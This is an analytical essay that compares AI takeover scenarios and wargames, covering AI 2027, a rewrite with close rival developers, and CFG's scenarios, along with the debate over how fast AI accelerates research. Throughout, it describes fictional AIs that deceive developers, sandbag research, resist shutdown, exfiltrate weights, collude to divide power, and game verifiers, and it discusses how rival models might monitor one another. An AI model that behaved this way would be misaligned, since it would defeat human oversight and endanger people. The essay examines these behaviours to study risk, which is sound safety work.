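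Angel-3 is still misaligned in the sense that matters to its developer, and it still deceives people in order to choose its successor's goals, but what happens afterwards is different. AI 202x gives only a weak reason to expect such a gentle AI, which is that groups of minds tend towards one of two outlooks, one willing to wipe people out and the other opposed to it. AI 2027's own supplement describes a much wider range of possible goals. Even so, the variant illustrates that whether capturing a successor leads to extinction depends on the capturing AI's goals.

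AI 202x also describes a safeguard that OpenBrain lacks. In one branch, the American government merges the leading companies but keeps their different models, which check one another's work and design the successor together. People can read the messages between the models, and a model that objects to the plan can expose the others. The safeguard fails if none of the models is on humanity's side, or if the merged project trusts a single misaligned one. Rival models also test each other in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the group's rewrite of AI 2027.

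AI 2027 and Cotra both assume that automated research leads to rapid growth in capabilities. The five scenarios in *The future of AI*, by the think tank CFG, differ on whether it does, and therefore on how fast AI progresses. They also differ in how concentrated development is, and each has two endings.

In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, AIs influence the training of later AIs, but they do it badly and without a plan, so the result is unreliable products rather than a loyal successor. Companies have AI coding agents write verifiers, the programs that score other models during training. The models learn to trick the verifiers instead of mastering the tasks, and the AI-written verifiers are especially easy to trick. The leading company then bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, investment collapses, and by 2029 AI is a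 cheap and ordinary tool.

In the other ending the run succeeds, and a rival called OmniAI matches it four months later. OmniAI publishes its model's weights with safeguards against misuse, but a research collective breaks those safeguards by December 2027. Criminals use the altered model to overwhelm shops, local governments and logistics networks with ransomware. None of this requires an AI with goals of its own, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

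"Big AI" is closer to OpenBrain's world in that a few companies dominate. Their AI agents are very capable but still need human oversight. One ending, "silicon blackmail", considers what happens if those companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. The danger in this ending comes from the companies that own the AI. A dominant developer can be a serious problem even when its models do as they are told, so aligning the models would not solve it.

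CFG chose its scenarios partly because they were varied and thought-provoking, so including a plateau in one and dominant companies in another does not indicate how likely either is. These scenarios were also not all independent. CFG got informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027. Cotra reviewed AI 2027 before publication, as did Carl Shulman, Buck Shlegeris and Holden Karnofsky, all of whom she had thanked for helping with her own report. Agreement among the scenarios is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among forecasters who had never discussed their work with each other.

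### What happens when people play it out

Tabletop exercises bring in people who didn't write the story. Past players in the AI Futures Project's exercise include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the story because the organisers regard that as the last point at which the story is anywhere close to a robust prediction. They think major government intervention is unlikely before then and that governments will consider extreme measures afterwards.

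*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* lists the American president, China and the head of the leading AI company among the wargame's roles. Steven Adler played the AI in a session with about a dozen people, one of whom represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, Adler explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. His character became more capable every round, including at training more powerful AIs, at the speed AI 2027 forecasts. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own preservation over what was right for humanity.

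The AI Futures Project describes the results of its more than 30 runs only in general terms. Most end with superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes is misaligned. In some runs, governments barely react and power passes to the leading company. Every run has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. The project's *About Us* page gives no figures for how often AIs take over or governments sign a treaty.

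Changing the starting premises can change who wins. One player took part in two variants. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. The second variant gave those qualities to China instead, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and international influence, so it had little to offer an American side that didn't want to slow down. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left hardly any time for diplomacy. Two games can't establish a pattern, but it is plausible that a pause depends most on the agreement of the country in the lead.

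The second game also suggested another way for AIs to influence later training. An AI might follow its Spec and accept correction, yet still persuade the people in charge to rewrite the Spec to suit its values, without tampering with training code. The fictional companies' tests missed the AI's misalignment because they mainly looked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Copies with different standing instructions often came into conflict, and the AIs didn't form a single bloc, although the five largest factions held roughly 90% of the world's computing power.

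Other organisers have run exercises with different rules. In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have developed since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found companies usually end up racing, and that they stress safety when talking to governments but often neglect it internally. The racing is weak evidence, because the designers made the game to simulate a race. The inconsistency about safety is more interesting, because players chose to act that way and it resembles OpenBrain's behaviour before the committee's vote.

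RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players acted as a simulated National Security Council committee and recommended an American response. An exercise like this may show that officials lack a plan or disagree about who is in charge, but it can't show how often such a crisis would happen, because the organisers decide in advance that it does.

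The dice in Adler's game raise the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that four of the six faces give the AI misaligned values, that a misaligned AI takes over in three games out of four, and that an aligned one never does. AIs would then take over in 4/6 × 3/4, or half, of all games. If the organisers changed the dice so that only two faces gave misaligned values, the rate would fall to a quarter, even if the players behaved as before. A published takeover rate would therefore partly reflect the organisers' opinion about how hard alignment is.

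The small number of games adds to the uncertainty. If AIs won 15 of 30 games, their true win rate under those rules could easily be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The AI Futures Project would like millions of people to play an online version, possibly with language models in the other roles. That would make the sample large enough, but the results would still depend on the rules. Payne found that language models playing crisis games used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. In similar games described in War on the Rocks, models chose ways out of the crisis until the researchers changed the game. Those researchers suspect that a game's objectives cause escalation more than the models' own tendencies do, though they had only three cases with a few runs each.

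Exercises are most informative about the choices organisers leave to players, especially when the players know the real job. If people who have worked in government repeatedly turned down a pause under pressure, that would be modest evidence about step 6, the vote to keep using Agent-4. Exercises are much less informative about what a superhuman AI could do. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would have better plans than his, which makes the game too easy for the humans. But if the facilitators let an AI persuade people more easily than it really could, the game becomes too hard, and nobody knows which error is larger.

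| Scenario or exercise | Who leads | Copies of one model? | How AIs influence later training | What could have stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | OpenBrain, two months ahead of DeepCent | Yes, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve it | A vote to stop using Agent-4 |
| Cotra's Alex | Magma, the only developer in the story | Yes, hundreds of thousands or more | Copies improve Alex and seize its rewards, with no separate successor | A pause, or training that supervises more than behaviour |
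| AI 202x | OpenBrain | Angel-3 inside OpenBrain, different models at its rivals | Angel-3 designs Angel-5 to serve its ideals | Rival models exposing Angel-3 |
| CFG's "Plateau" | Several companies, with FrontierAI slightly ahead | No, many different models | Coding agents write flawed verifiers, without a plan | No AI takeover occurs |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | An American company, with China running a stolen copy | At the start, though factions can form | The AI trains stronger AIs, and might persuade people to change the Spec | An American-led pause, in one variant |

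## What changes when several developers are close to the lead

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. By early 2026, the AI Futures Project saw several real companies competing for the lead and thought this would probably continue. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* rewrites the story to reflect this closer competition. A single author wrote it during an alignment research programme. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events, which they consider at least plausible.

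The rewrite adds two fictional American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2, which it adapts and renames Deep-1. The author kept AI 2027's dates to avoid changing too much at once. He thinks much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035, because the plot depends more on how fast AI research accelerates than on when the acceleration happens.

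### A rival's model tests Agent-4

The three American companies initially differ on whether to adopt neuralese. OpenBrain adopts it first, producing Agent-3, and NeuroMorph soon follows with Neuro-2. Elaris also experiments with neuralese but finds that it makes cheating on tasks harder to catch. Elaris values its reputation for reliability, so it sticks with readable reasoning and tries to make it more efficient.

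Competition for customers and investors also pushes the companies to release strong models earlier. In May or June, a hospital network has Neuro-2 update the software that dispenses its medicines. To make the system faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely needed safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. Its records show that it had identified the risk of an overdose and went ahead without telling the engineers. NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for testing and sets aside $1.5 billion for research into understanding and controlling AI.

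After the deaths, NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris devotes 7% and OpenBrain 3%. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research on reading models' internal activity to help train a neuralese model, Elara-3, that doesn't show the bad behaviour of its earlier attempts. Elara-3 turns out to be aligned, but nobody can be sure of that yet.

Agent-4 arrives at OpenBrain in September. As in AI 2027, it is adversarially misaligned and wants to align its successors to itself. This time it also plans for getting caught. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work, so it lets the next Chinese theft succeed. If it copied its weights to outside computers instead, it would have few chips, no powerful ally, and no excuse if someone noticed. DeepCent gets the weights in early October, and OpenBrain doesn't find out.

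Deep-1 now runs most of DeepCent's research. It is misaligned too, and it expects to lose to the Americans, who have more computing power, so it agrees to cooperate with Agent-4. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two models then work together at DeepCent, and Agent-4's insights make Deep-1 far more capable.

On 10 October a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment to the *New York Times*. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share. Elaris takes over NeuroMorph, and the merged company adopts Elara-3 as its main model. The President then orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment under Department of Energy supervision.

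For a week, the department runs several copies of each model, cut off from the rest of their collectives to prevent collusion, and gives them the complete memories and outputs of both models. The copies try to decode each other's neuralese, set each other realistic tasks and examine each other's internals for signs of deception. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's.

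The human experts find the results ambiguous, but they agree that an adversarially misaligned model could probably protect its goals from further training, so its developer would have to shut it down and train a new one differently. The White House decides that OpenBrain can't keep running a model that is more likely than not misaligned, and orders it to shut down every copy of Agent-4. Elara-3 continues under strict controls.

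### Agent-4 loses its place at OpenBrain but gains a quarter of space

The shutdown comes in late October, before Agent-4 has built Agent-5. In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-5 would have arrived in November.

Agent-4 still has copies at DeepCent. The Chinese developers eventually freeze them as a precaution, because Deep-1, renamed Deep-2, is almost as good. Before then, Agent-4 sends its weights to a handful of cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers around the world.

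The United States has meanwhile fallen behind China for the first time. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Elaris has more than 300,000 automated researchers working on improving Elara-3, and it devotes 20% of its computing power to alignment and control.

On 5 November Agent-4 posts its weights online and contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It claims the Americans shut it down because it refused to help them dominate the world. The United States threatens to punish any government that runs Agent-4 and offers to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that let American inspectors into their datacentres. Over a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. Agent-4 secretly helps criminal groups, which gives governments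 more reason to ask for its help against crime. It also gains control of drones and missiles. Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and Elara-3 is catching up.

In December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China hint at a nuclear response if American AI development continues. Elara-3 persuades the American government to keep its retaliation limited. Agent-4 and Deep-2, which had hoped for a world war, then offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone in return for 75% of the rest of the universe, with 50% going to Deep-2 and 25% to Agent-4. Elara-3 would look after the remaining 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies.

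Elara-3 tells the White House about the offer, and the White House accepts. Other governments know only about a treaty to limit AI development. The three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both the public treaty and the secret deal. For the first few months, the treaty requires countries to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. By the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

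Humanity survives and eventually settles its share of space under an American-led world government. This is much better than AI 2027's race ending, in which almost everyone dies, but people still lose three quarters of what they might have had. The author was unsure whether the deal would hold or break down into a world war, and wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

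Agent-4 therefore fails to control its successor at OpenBrain but still helps design the AI that ends up on most of the world's chips. It has much less influence than in AI 2027, because it has to bargain with two other AIs, one of which represents people. The author tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. He couldn't tell whether the problems reflected something about the world or only the limits of his imagination, especially as he had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027.

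### Why the rewrite does not isolate the effect of competition

The author deliberately changed two things, adding close rivals and having Agent-4 fight its shutdown. Kokotajlo agrees that Agent-4 gives up too easily in AI 2027's slowdown ending. The author also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and persuasion by the AIs more important. Any of these changes could explain part of the different outcome.

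Having close rivals probably accounts for much of what goes well. The government has an alternative to Agent-4, and officials are readier to act after a rival rushes its model to market and causes hospital deaths. Agent-4's resistance leads to much of the harm, including its alliance with Deep-1 and the loss of three quarters of space. If Agent-4 had stayed in its datacentre and accepted the shutdown, the same competition might have led to a far better ending.

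Separating the effect of close rivals from the effect of Agent-4's resistance would take at least two more scenarios, one with close rivals and an Agent-4 that doesn't resist, and one with a dominant OpenBrain and an Agent-4 that resists. Even a full set of scenarios would show only what their writers found plausible.

Elara-3's alignment matters just as much. The author argues that having more developers makes it likelier that at least one will succeed at alignment. If, for example, each of three companies had an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, but the chance that all three succeed would be 0.2³, or less than 1%. The world would probably contain at least one misaligned model and might contain no aligned ones.

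If all three companies used similar methods and failed for the same reasons, the 49% would drop back towards 20%. Such correlated misalignment would remove much of the benefit of having several developers. The rewrite has less correlated misalignment because Elaris adopts neuralese more slowly and spends more on safety than OpenBrain does. The author chose this, and a company one month behind might just as easily cut its safety work to catch up.

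When a reader on the AI Futures Project blog doubted that Elara-3 would be so well aligned, the author replied that he is more optimistic about alignment than most of the team. He also thinks the real government's response would quite likely be inadequate or misguided, unlike the one in his scenario.

He gives little weight to the idea that closer competition would make companies more reckless, because OpenBrain already devotes only 3% of its computing power to alignment in AI 2027, leaving little to cut. That may be true of OpenBrain, but it doesn't explain why its rivals would devote two or three times as much.

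The author is undecided about whether a mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs would be safer overall. An aligned AI can tell the truth, which is easier to defend than a false story, and people may help it. A misaligned AI can use methods that its opponent won't, and it doesn't have to ask permission. He also expects honesty to carry over from one model to the next. Elara-2 tells its developers the truth about its own behaviour, so they notice when training starts to distort it and can correct it before they build Elara-3. He adds that this is fragile, since other goals could outweigh honesty during training.

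Kokotajlo liked the rewrite but found its sequence of upheavals followed by a grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic. He still takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He also thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything.

### The case against a single leader

Critics had questioned OpenBrain's dominance well before the rewrite. In a long response to AI 2027, Gatlen Culp asked why DeepCent remains a close competitor while companies like Anthropic and Google DeepMind barely appear. Culp quotes Alexander's explanation that the intelligence explosion happens so fast that even a short lead becomes a large gap in ability. But if a short lead leaves the other American companies behind, it should leave DeepCent behind too.

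The theft of Agent-2 partly answers this, because DeepCent gets a copy of OpenBrain's work while the other American companies have to make their own. But Gatlen gives reasons to expect the American companies to stay closer together. They can study OpenBrain's released models, read its papers and hire its staff. The number of top researchers can't grow as quickly as a company's budget. Companies such as Google and Meta also have enough political influence to make it hard for the government to favour one rival.

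Max Harms goes further in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of human extinction from AI. He describes the leading companies as "largely within spitting distance of each other" and calls it very wrong to treat one as three or more months ahead. Companies that fall behind can benefit from the leader's progress, because employees change jobs or talk at parties, researchers publish, and spies steal secrets. He points out that OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. He expects that when one company has a model like Agent-2, its rivals will be training theirs less than two months behind.

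Harms still considers the "race" ending the only realistic path in AI 2027, and he thinks 2028 is the most likely year for humans to lose control. He expects several closely matched companies to race harder and China to be more of a threat. Someone can therefore reject the idea that OpenBrain would dominate and still expect a disaster.

Another critic agrees that it would be risky if companies faced no competition and used their best models only internally. But he expects many companies to keep training and releasing models quickly, with each model differing less from the last than Agent-4 does from Agent-3. If developers do their job well, each model should also be better aligned than the one before.

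One of AI 2027's authors replied that developers can only see improvement in the kinds of misalignment they know how to test for. Other kinds could meanwhile be getting worse, as happens in AI 2027. Frequent releases would give outsiders more chances to find problems, but would not reveal a flaw that no test can detect.

A more hostile critic reads AI 2027 as a pitch to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenBrain's American rivals almost disappear and its Chinese rival exists mainly to give it somebody to beat. He also points out that a lead of three to nine months is almost impossible to prove or disprove. He had misread the progress multiplier as comparing OpenBrain with its competitors, but later accepted the correction.

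A published reply to this critic argues that the leader's identity hardly matters, because if every American AI company vanished, DeepCent would probably automate its research too and end up with its own misaligned equivalent of Agent-4. DeepCent does produce a misaligned model in AI 2027. The reply answers the charge of favouring OpenAI well, since any leader could make OpenBrain's mistakes. But it doesn't show that the rest of the plot would work with several leaders, because a second developer could catch problems the first one missed.

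### Which of the nine steps depend on one company being far ahead

The early steps take place inside a single company, so they could happen at several companies at once. Close rivals start to matter once people have reason to suspect Agent-4.

| Step in AI 2027 | Does it need a dominant developer? | What close rivals change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. OpenBrain hands its research to copies of one model | No | Each company has more reason to do the same |
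| 2. Training rewards success more than honesty | No | Companies may cut safety work, but one may also find a better method |
| 3. The collective protects itself | No | Very little |
| 4. Agent-4 holds back on research that threatens it | No | Another model's results may reveal that Agent-4 is underperforming |
| 5. The evidence remains circumstantial | Partly | Another company's model can examine Agent-4 |
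| 6. The committee votes to continue | Partly | The government has a replacement, but OpenBrain has more to lose |
| 7. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 | Partly | Someone may stop Agent-4 before it finishes |
| 8. Agent-5's monitors fail | Mostly | A comparable model from outside could monitor Agent-5 |
| 9. Agent-5 makes a deal with DeepCent's AI | No, it needs a second powerful AI | More AIs may take part in the deal |

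Holding back becomes riskier for Agent-4 when other companies are working on the same problems. If Agent-4 reports that an interpretability method doesn't work and Elara-3 then gets it to work, OpenBrain has evidence it couldn't have obtained from copies of Agent-4. Agent-4 also can't slow capabilities research much without letting a rival overtake OpenBrain, and Agent-4 could then lose its position.

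A rival's model is hard to use as an auditor because it might make the same accusation whether or not it was true. Suppose officials initially think Agent-4 is as likely to be misaligned as not. If Elara-3 would accuse a misaligned Agent-4 90% of the time and an aligned one 30% of the time, an accusation raises the probability of misalignment to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. But if Elara-3 would accuse Agent-4 90% of the time in either case, perhaps to remove a competitor, an accusation leaves the probability at 50%.

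Elaris has a similar conflict of interest, because it receives most of OpenBrain's computing power soon after its model helps to condemn Agent-4. Testing in both directions and putting the Department of Energy in charge reduce this problem, but in the rewrite they still don't give officials a clear answer. The White House has to act on a probability, much as the committee does in AI 2027, but, unlike the committee, it has another model to fall back on.

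That advantage doesn't last long. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in October, and the President gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power in November. The United States then depends on a single company and a single model again, with no American rival left to check Elara-3. In the rewrite, Elara-3 happens to be aligned, but if it weren't, the merger would have recreated AI 2027's problem.

### A leader too far ahead to check and a rival too close to ignore

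AI 2027 seems to require OpenBrain to be so far ahead that no other company's model can check Agent-4, yet also to have a rival close enough that OpenBrain fears pausing. If both conditions applied to the same gap, the scenario would work only when that gap fell within a narrow range.

AI 2027 needs a hostile rival close to the lead and no friendly one. These conditions are easier to meet together because they can apply to different companies. DeepCent is close, but US officials could not borrow or trust its model, and the American companies that might help with an audit are well behind. The scenario would still work if DeepCent were level with OpenBrain.

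When OpenBrain has friendly rivals, as in the rewrite, the country loses less by shutting down Agent-4 because another American company can carry on, but OpenBrain stands to lose more. A pause of one or two months could let NeuroMorph or Elaris take its place, and in the rewrite OpenBrain does lose most of its computing power. Whether Agent-4 is shut down therefore depends heavily on who decides. In the rewrite, the President does. If OpenBrain's own leaders had the deciding votes, close American rivals might make them even less willing to stop.

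The opposite change, removing DeepCent so that OpenBrain has no close rival, would also weaken AI 2027. OpenBrain would have months to investigate Agent-4. Its leaders might still refuse, because slowing down would lose them power and money, but they couldn't argue that China was about to overtake them.

### How fast research makes a short lead large

Alexander's argument for a single leader depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI makes a company's algorithmic research 50 times faster, one month of it equals 50 months of unaided work, so a rival one month behind is missing about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Whether research could ever go that fast is disputed.

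Because computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, overall progress at a multiplier of 50 is (50 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 25 times as fast as usual. The lead would be equal to about two years of overall progress at the usual rate if the two companies had similar amounts of computing power.

| Progress multiplier | Worth of a one-month lead in unaided algorithmic progress | Worth in overall AI progress |
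|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 4 | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| 25 | 2 years | 13 months |
| 50 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 250 | 21 years | 10 years |

The table uses a constant multiplier for the whole month. In AI 2027 the multiplier roughly doubles between August and September, from 25 to about 50, so a rival on the same path one month later would be between two and four years behind in algorithms.

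That rival would still reach Agent-4's level after only one month. The importance of that delay depends on how much the leader, or the leader's AI, can do before then. In AI 2027, Agent-4 is in use from September, the committee votes in October, and Agent-5 arrives in November. An American rival one month behind would have a model as good as the original Agent-4 around the time of the vote. A rival two months behind would have one only when Agent-5 arrived. That would be too late to prevent Agent-5, and the rival's model probably wouldn't be good enough to monitor it.

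On AI 2027's timetable, only a few weeks may separate a useful rival from a useless one. Elaris starts the rewrite one month behind and falls further back over the summer because readable reasoning slows its research, so Elara-3 is weaker than Agent-4 when it has to test Agent-4. Unipolarity can develop even among companies that began the year almost level.

Acceleration also makes some ways of catching up less effective. An engineer who leaves OpenBrain and joins another company a month later would normally bring fairly recent ideas, but at a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain would have made another four years' worth of algorithmic progress that month. Papers and conversations would go out of date just as fast. Stealing a model's weights would still work, because the thief gets everything at once, and DeepCent relies on it in both stories. Harms may therefore be right about how companies keep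 up with one another today but overestimate how well those methods would work during an intelligence explosion.

The same arithmetic makes frequent releases less reassuring. Suppose a company wants each new model to add no more algorithmic progress than its researchers would make in two months without AI help. It would have to release a model about every two weeks at a multiplier of 4, and every 29 hours at a multiplier of 50, which would leave almost no time to test each model before the next.

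### What is known about real companies' leads

The lead among released models has changed often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes between February 2024 and June 2026, and a leader typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes similar shifts in business. OpenAI seemed unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, then Google became the front-runner, and by the following spring Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from business customers. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quickly joined the top models on important benchmarks.

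These changes count against a company having a large and lasting public lead like OpenBrain's. They fit the rewrite's starting point better, but they don't mean that the companies keep overtaking one another in research. If three equally good companies each released a new model every 21 weeks, at evenly spaced times, the newest model would take the lead every seven weeks even though the companies' research stayed level.

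Most of these short leads came before anything like the acceleration in AI 2027. At a multiplier of 50, a seven-week lead would equal 350 weeks of unaided algorithmic progress, or nearly seven years. The earlier leads therefore can't show that leads would remain harmless during such an acceleration, but they do make it harder to assume that one company will be comfortably ahead when it starts.

Rankings of released models can also hide leads in internal models, which matter most here. Suppose two companies finish equally good models in January. One releases its model in February, and the other uses its model only internally until July. For five months the first company appears to be ahead, although neither is. If the second company's model were better, the ranking would put the wrong company first. OpenAI waited about six months before releasing GPT-4. To tell who was ahead, outsiders would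 need to know when each company began using its best model internally and how good that model was.

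## The view that AI research and AI power grow too slowly for this story

AI 2027 depends on AI research becoming very fast. Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and finishes Agent-5 in November, so OpenBrain's staff have only a few weeks to work out what is wrong with Agent-4. Many critics doubt that AI will speed up research that much. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets that question aside and asks why only the leading AI benefits from faster research.

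### Research tied to the outside world

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made a well-known case for slow progress in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as AI 2027. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society.

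One reason is that it takes time to invent a method, build products with it and get people to use them. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give language models as an example of an invention and AI code editors as an example of a product built on them. People can't judge from a model's good test score whether the product is useful.

This objection only slightly weakens AI 2027's account of what happens inside OpenBrain, because Agent-4 can design Agent-5 without having customers or waiting for institutions such as hospitals and tax offices to reorganise.

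Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger objection, about research itself, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote later in 2025 with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini. They don't think a company could build "strong AGI", an AI that does virtually everything as well as top humans, in the lab, because it would need feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace of development. To learn how large building projects go wrong, for example, it would have to wait for some to go wrong, however fast it could think. They add that AIs can't remove these outside bottlenecks by improving their own technical design. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong if AIs did start improving themselves in a loop.

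### Bottlenecks inside the company

Even a company that needed nothing from outside would face Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up part of a process leaves the rest as the bottleneck. If AI did half of a research project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would go only twice as fast. A multiplier of 50 would require the unaccelerated part to take no more than 2% of the original time. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

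Experiments are another bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI researchers can't replace experiments with more thinking, each added copy will contribute less. Nobody knows how far they can do this, and the one attempt to measure it that the paper cites was inconclusive. AI 2027 already makes a large allowance for time spent waiting for experiments, but its size is a guess.

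Better algorithms may also be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. Real algorithms aren't this dependent on scale, but Cunningham and colleagues treat it as settled that past improvements have mostly favoured large training runs. In AI 2027, algorithms make years of progress in a single month while computing power grows at its usual rate, so OpenBrain might not yet have the chips to use some of Agent-4's discoveries.

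### What the AI Futures Project accepts and disputes

The group's main reply is that these limits are temporary. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and to come out of it so capable that present claims about what AI can't do no longer matter. The group calls its entire body of forecasts the best argument for this, so the reply is only as strong as those forecasts.

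In the joint statement, all six authors accept that when AI automates part of the research process, something else becomes the bottleneck, so total progress speeds up "but not dramatically so". They disagree about what happens once AIs can do all of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the normal-technology view would have failed if strong AGI arrived and came into use within a decade.

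AI 2027 fits this agreement a little awkwardly. Its multiplier reaches 25 in August 2027, before Agent-4 arrives, and that speed-up already seems dramatic. A footnote in Asterisk partly allows for this by saying that the AI 2027 authors think AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI.

They have also pushed back their own forecasts. When they published AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. By the time of the joint statement, Kokotajlo's was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. They attribute the change to events since publication and to improvements in their timelines model. The joint statement's six authors, including these three, all thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

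### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, and means that AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at level 4 or at level 3, where AI works under close human direction. Anthropic found no work at level 5, where AI chooses the problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement.

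Anthropic measured itself, using Slack messages and other internal records, and looked at who does the work rather than how fast it goes. If the 26% had once taken 26% of the time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably speeds up much of the other work, but Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In AI 2027, the pace of overall progress doubles at a multiplier of 3, which OpenBrain reaches with Agent-2.

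The main shortfall seems to be in AI's judgement rather than in the number of AI workers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. It describes this as the gap between current AI and a system that could design its own successor. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, whereas AI 2027 has OpenBrain running thousands of copies of Agent-2 in January 2027, though an agent and a copy may not be quite the same unit.

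In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question from each of two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

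The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team tried on one of the questions, ran out of money in just over two days but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

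Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor both helped run the study, and the team acknowledges that some of its core members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. It also doesn't know how much of a leading company's progress depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a known score, which agents already do well. Still, the result fits Anthropic's description of Claude. These agents resemble Agent-3, which is good at engineering but lacks research taste, much more than Agent-4.

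### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating even if a company's staff and computing power stopped growing. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find still better algorithms, but the gains may shrink each time round. In the paper's model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

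- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets this at 1.
- **The effect of better models on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
- **The effect of better algorithms on models.** The paper puts this at 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index.

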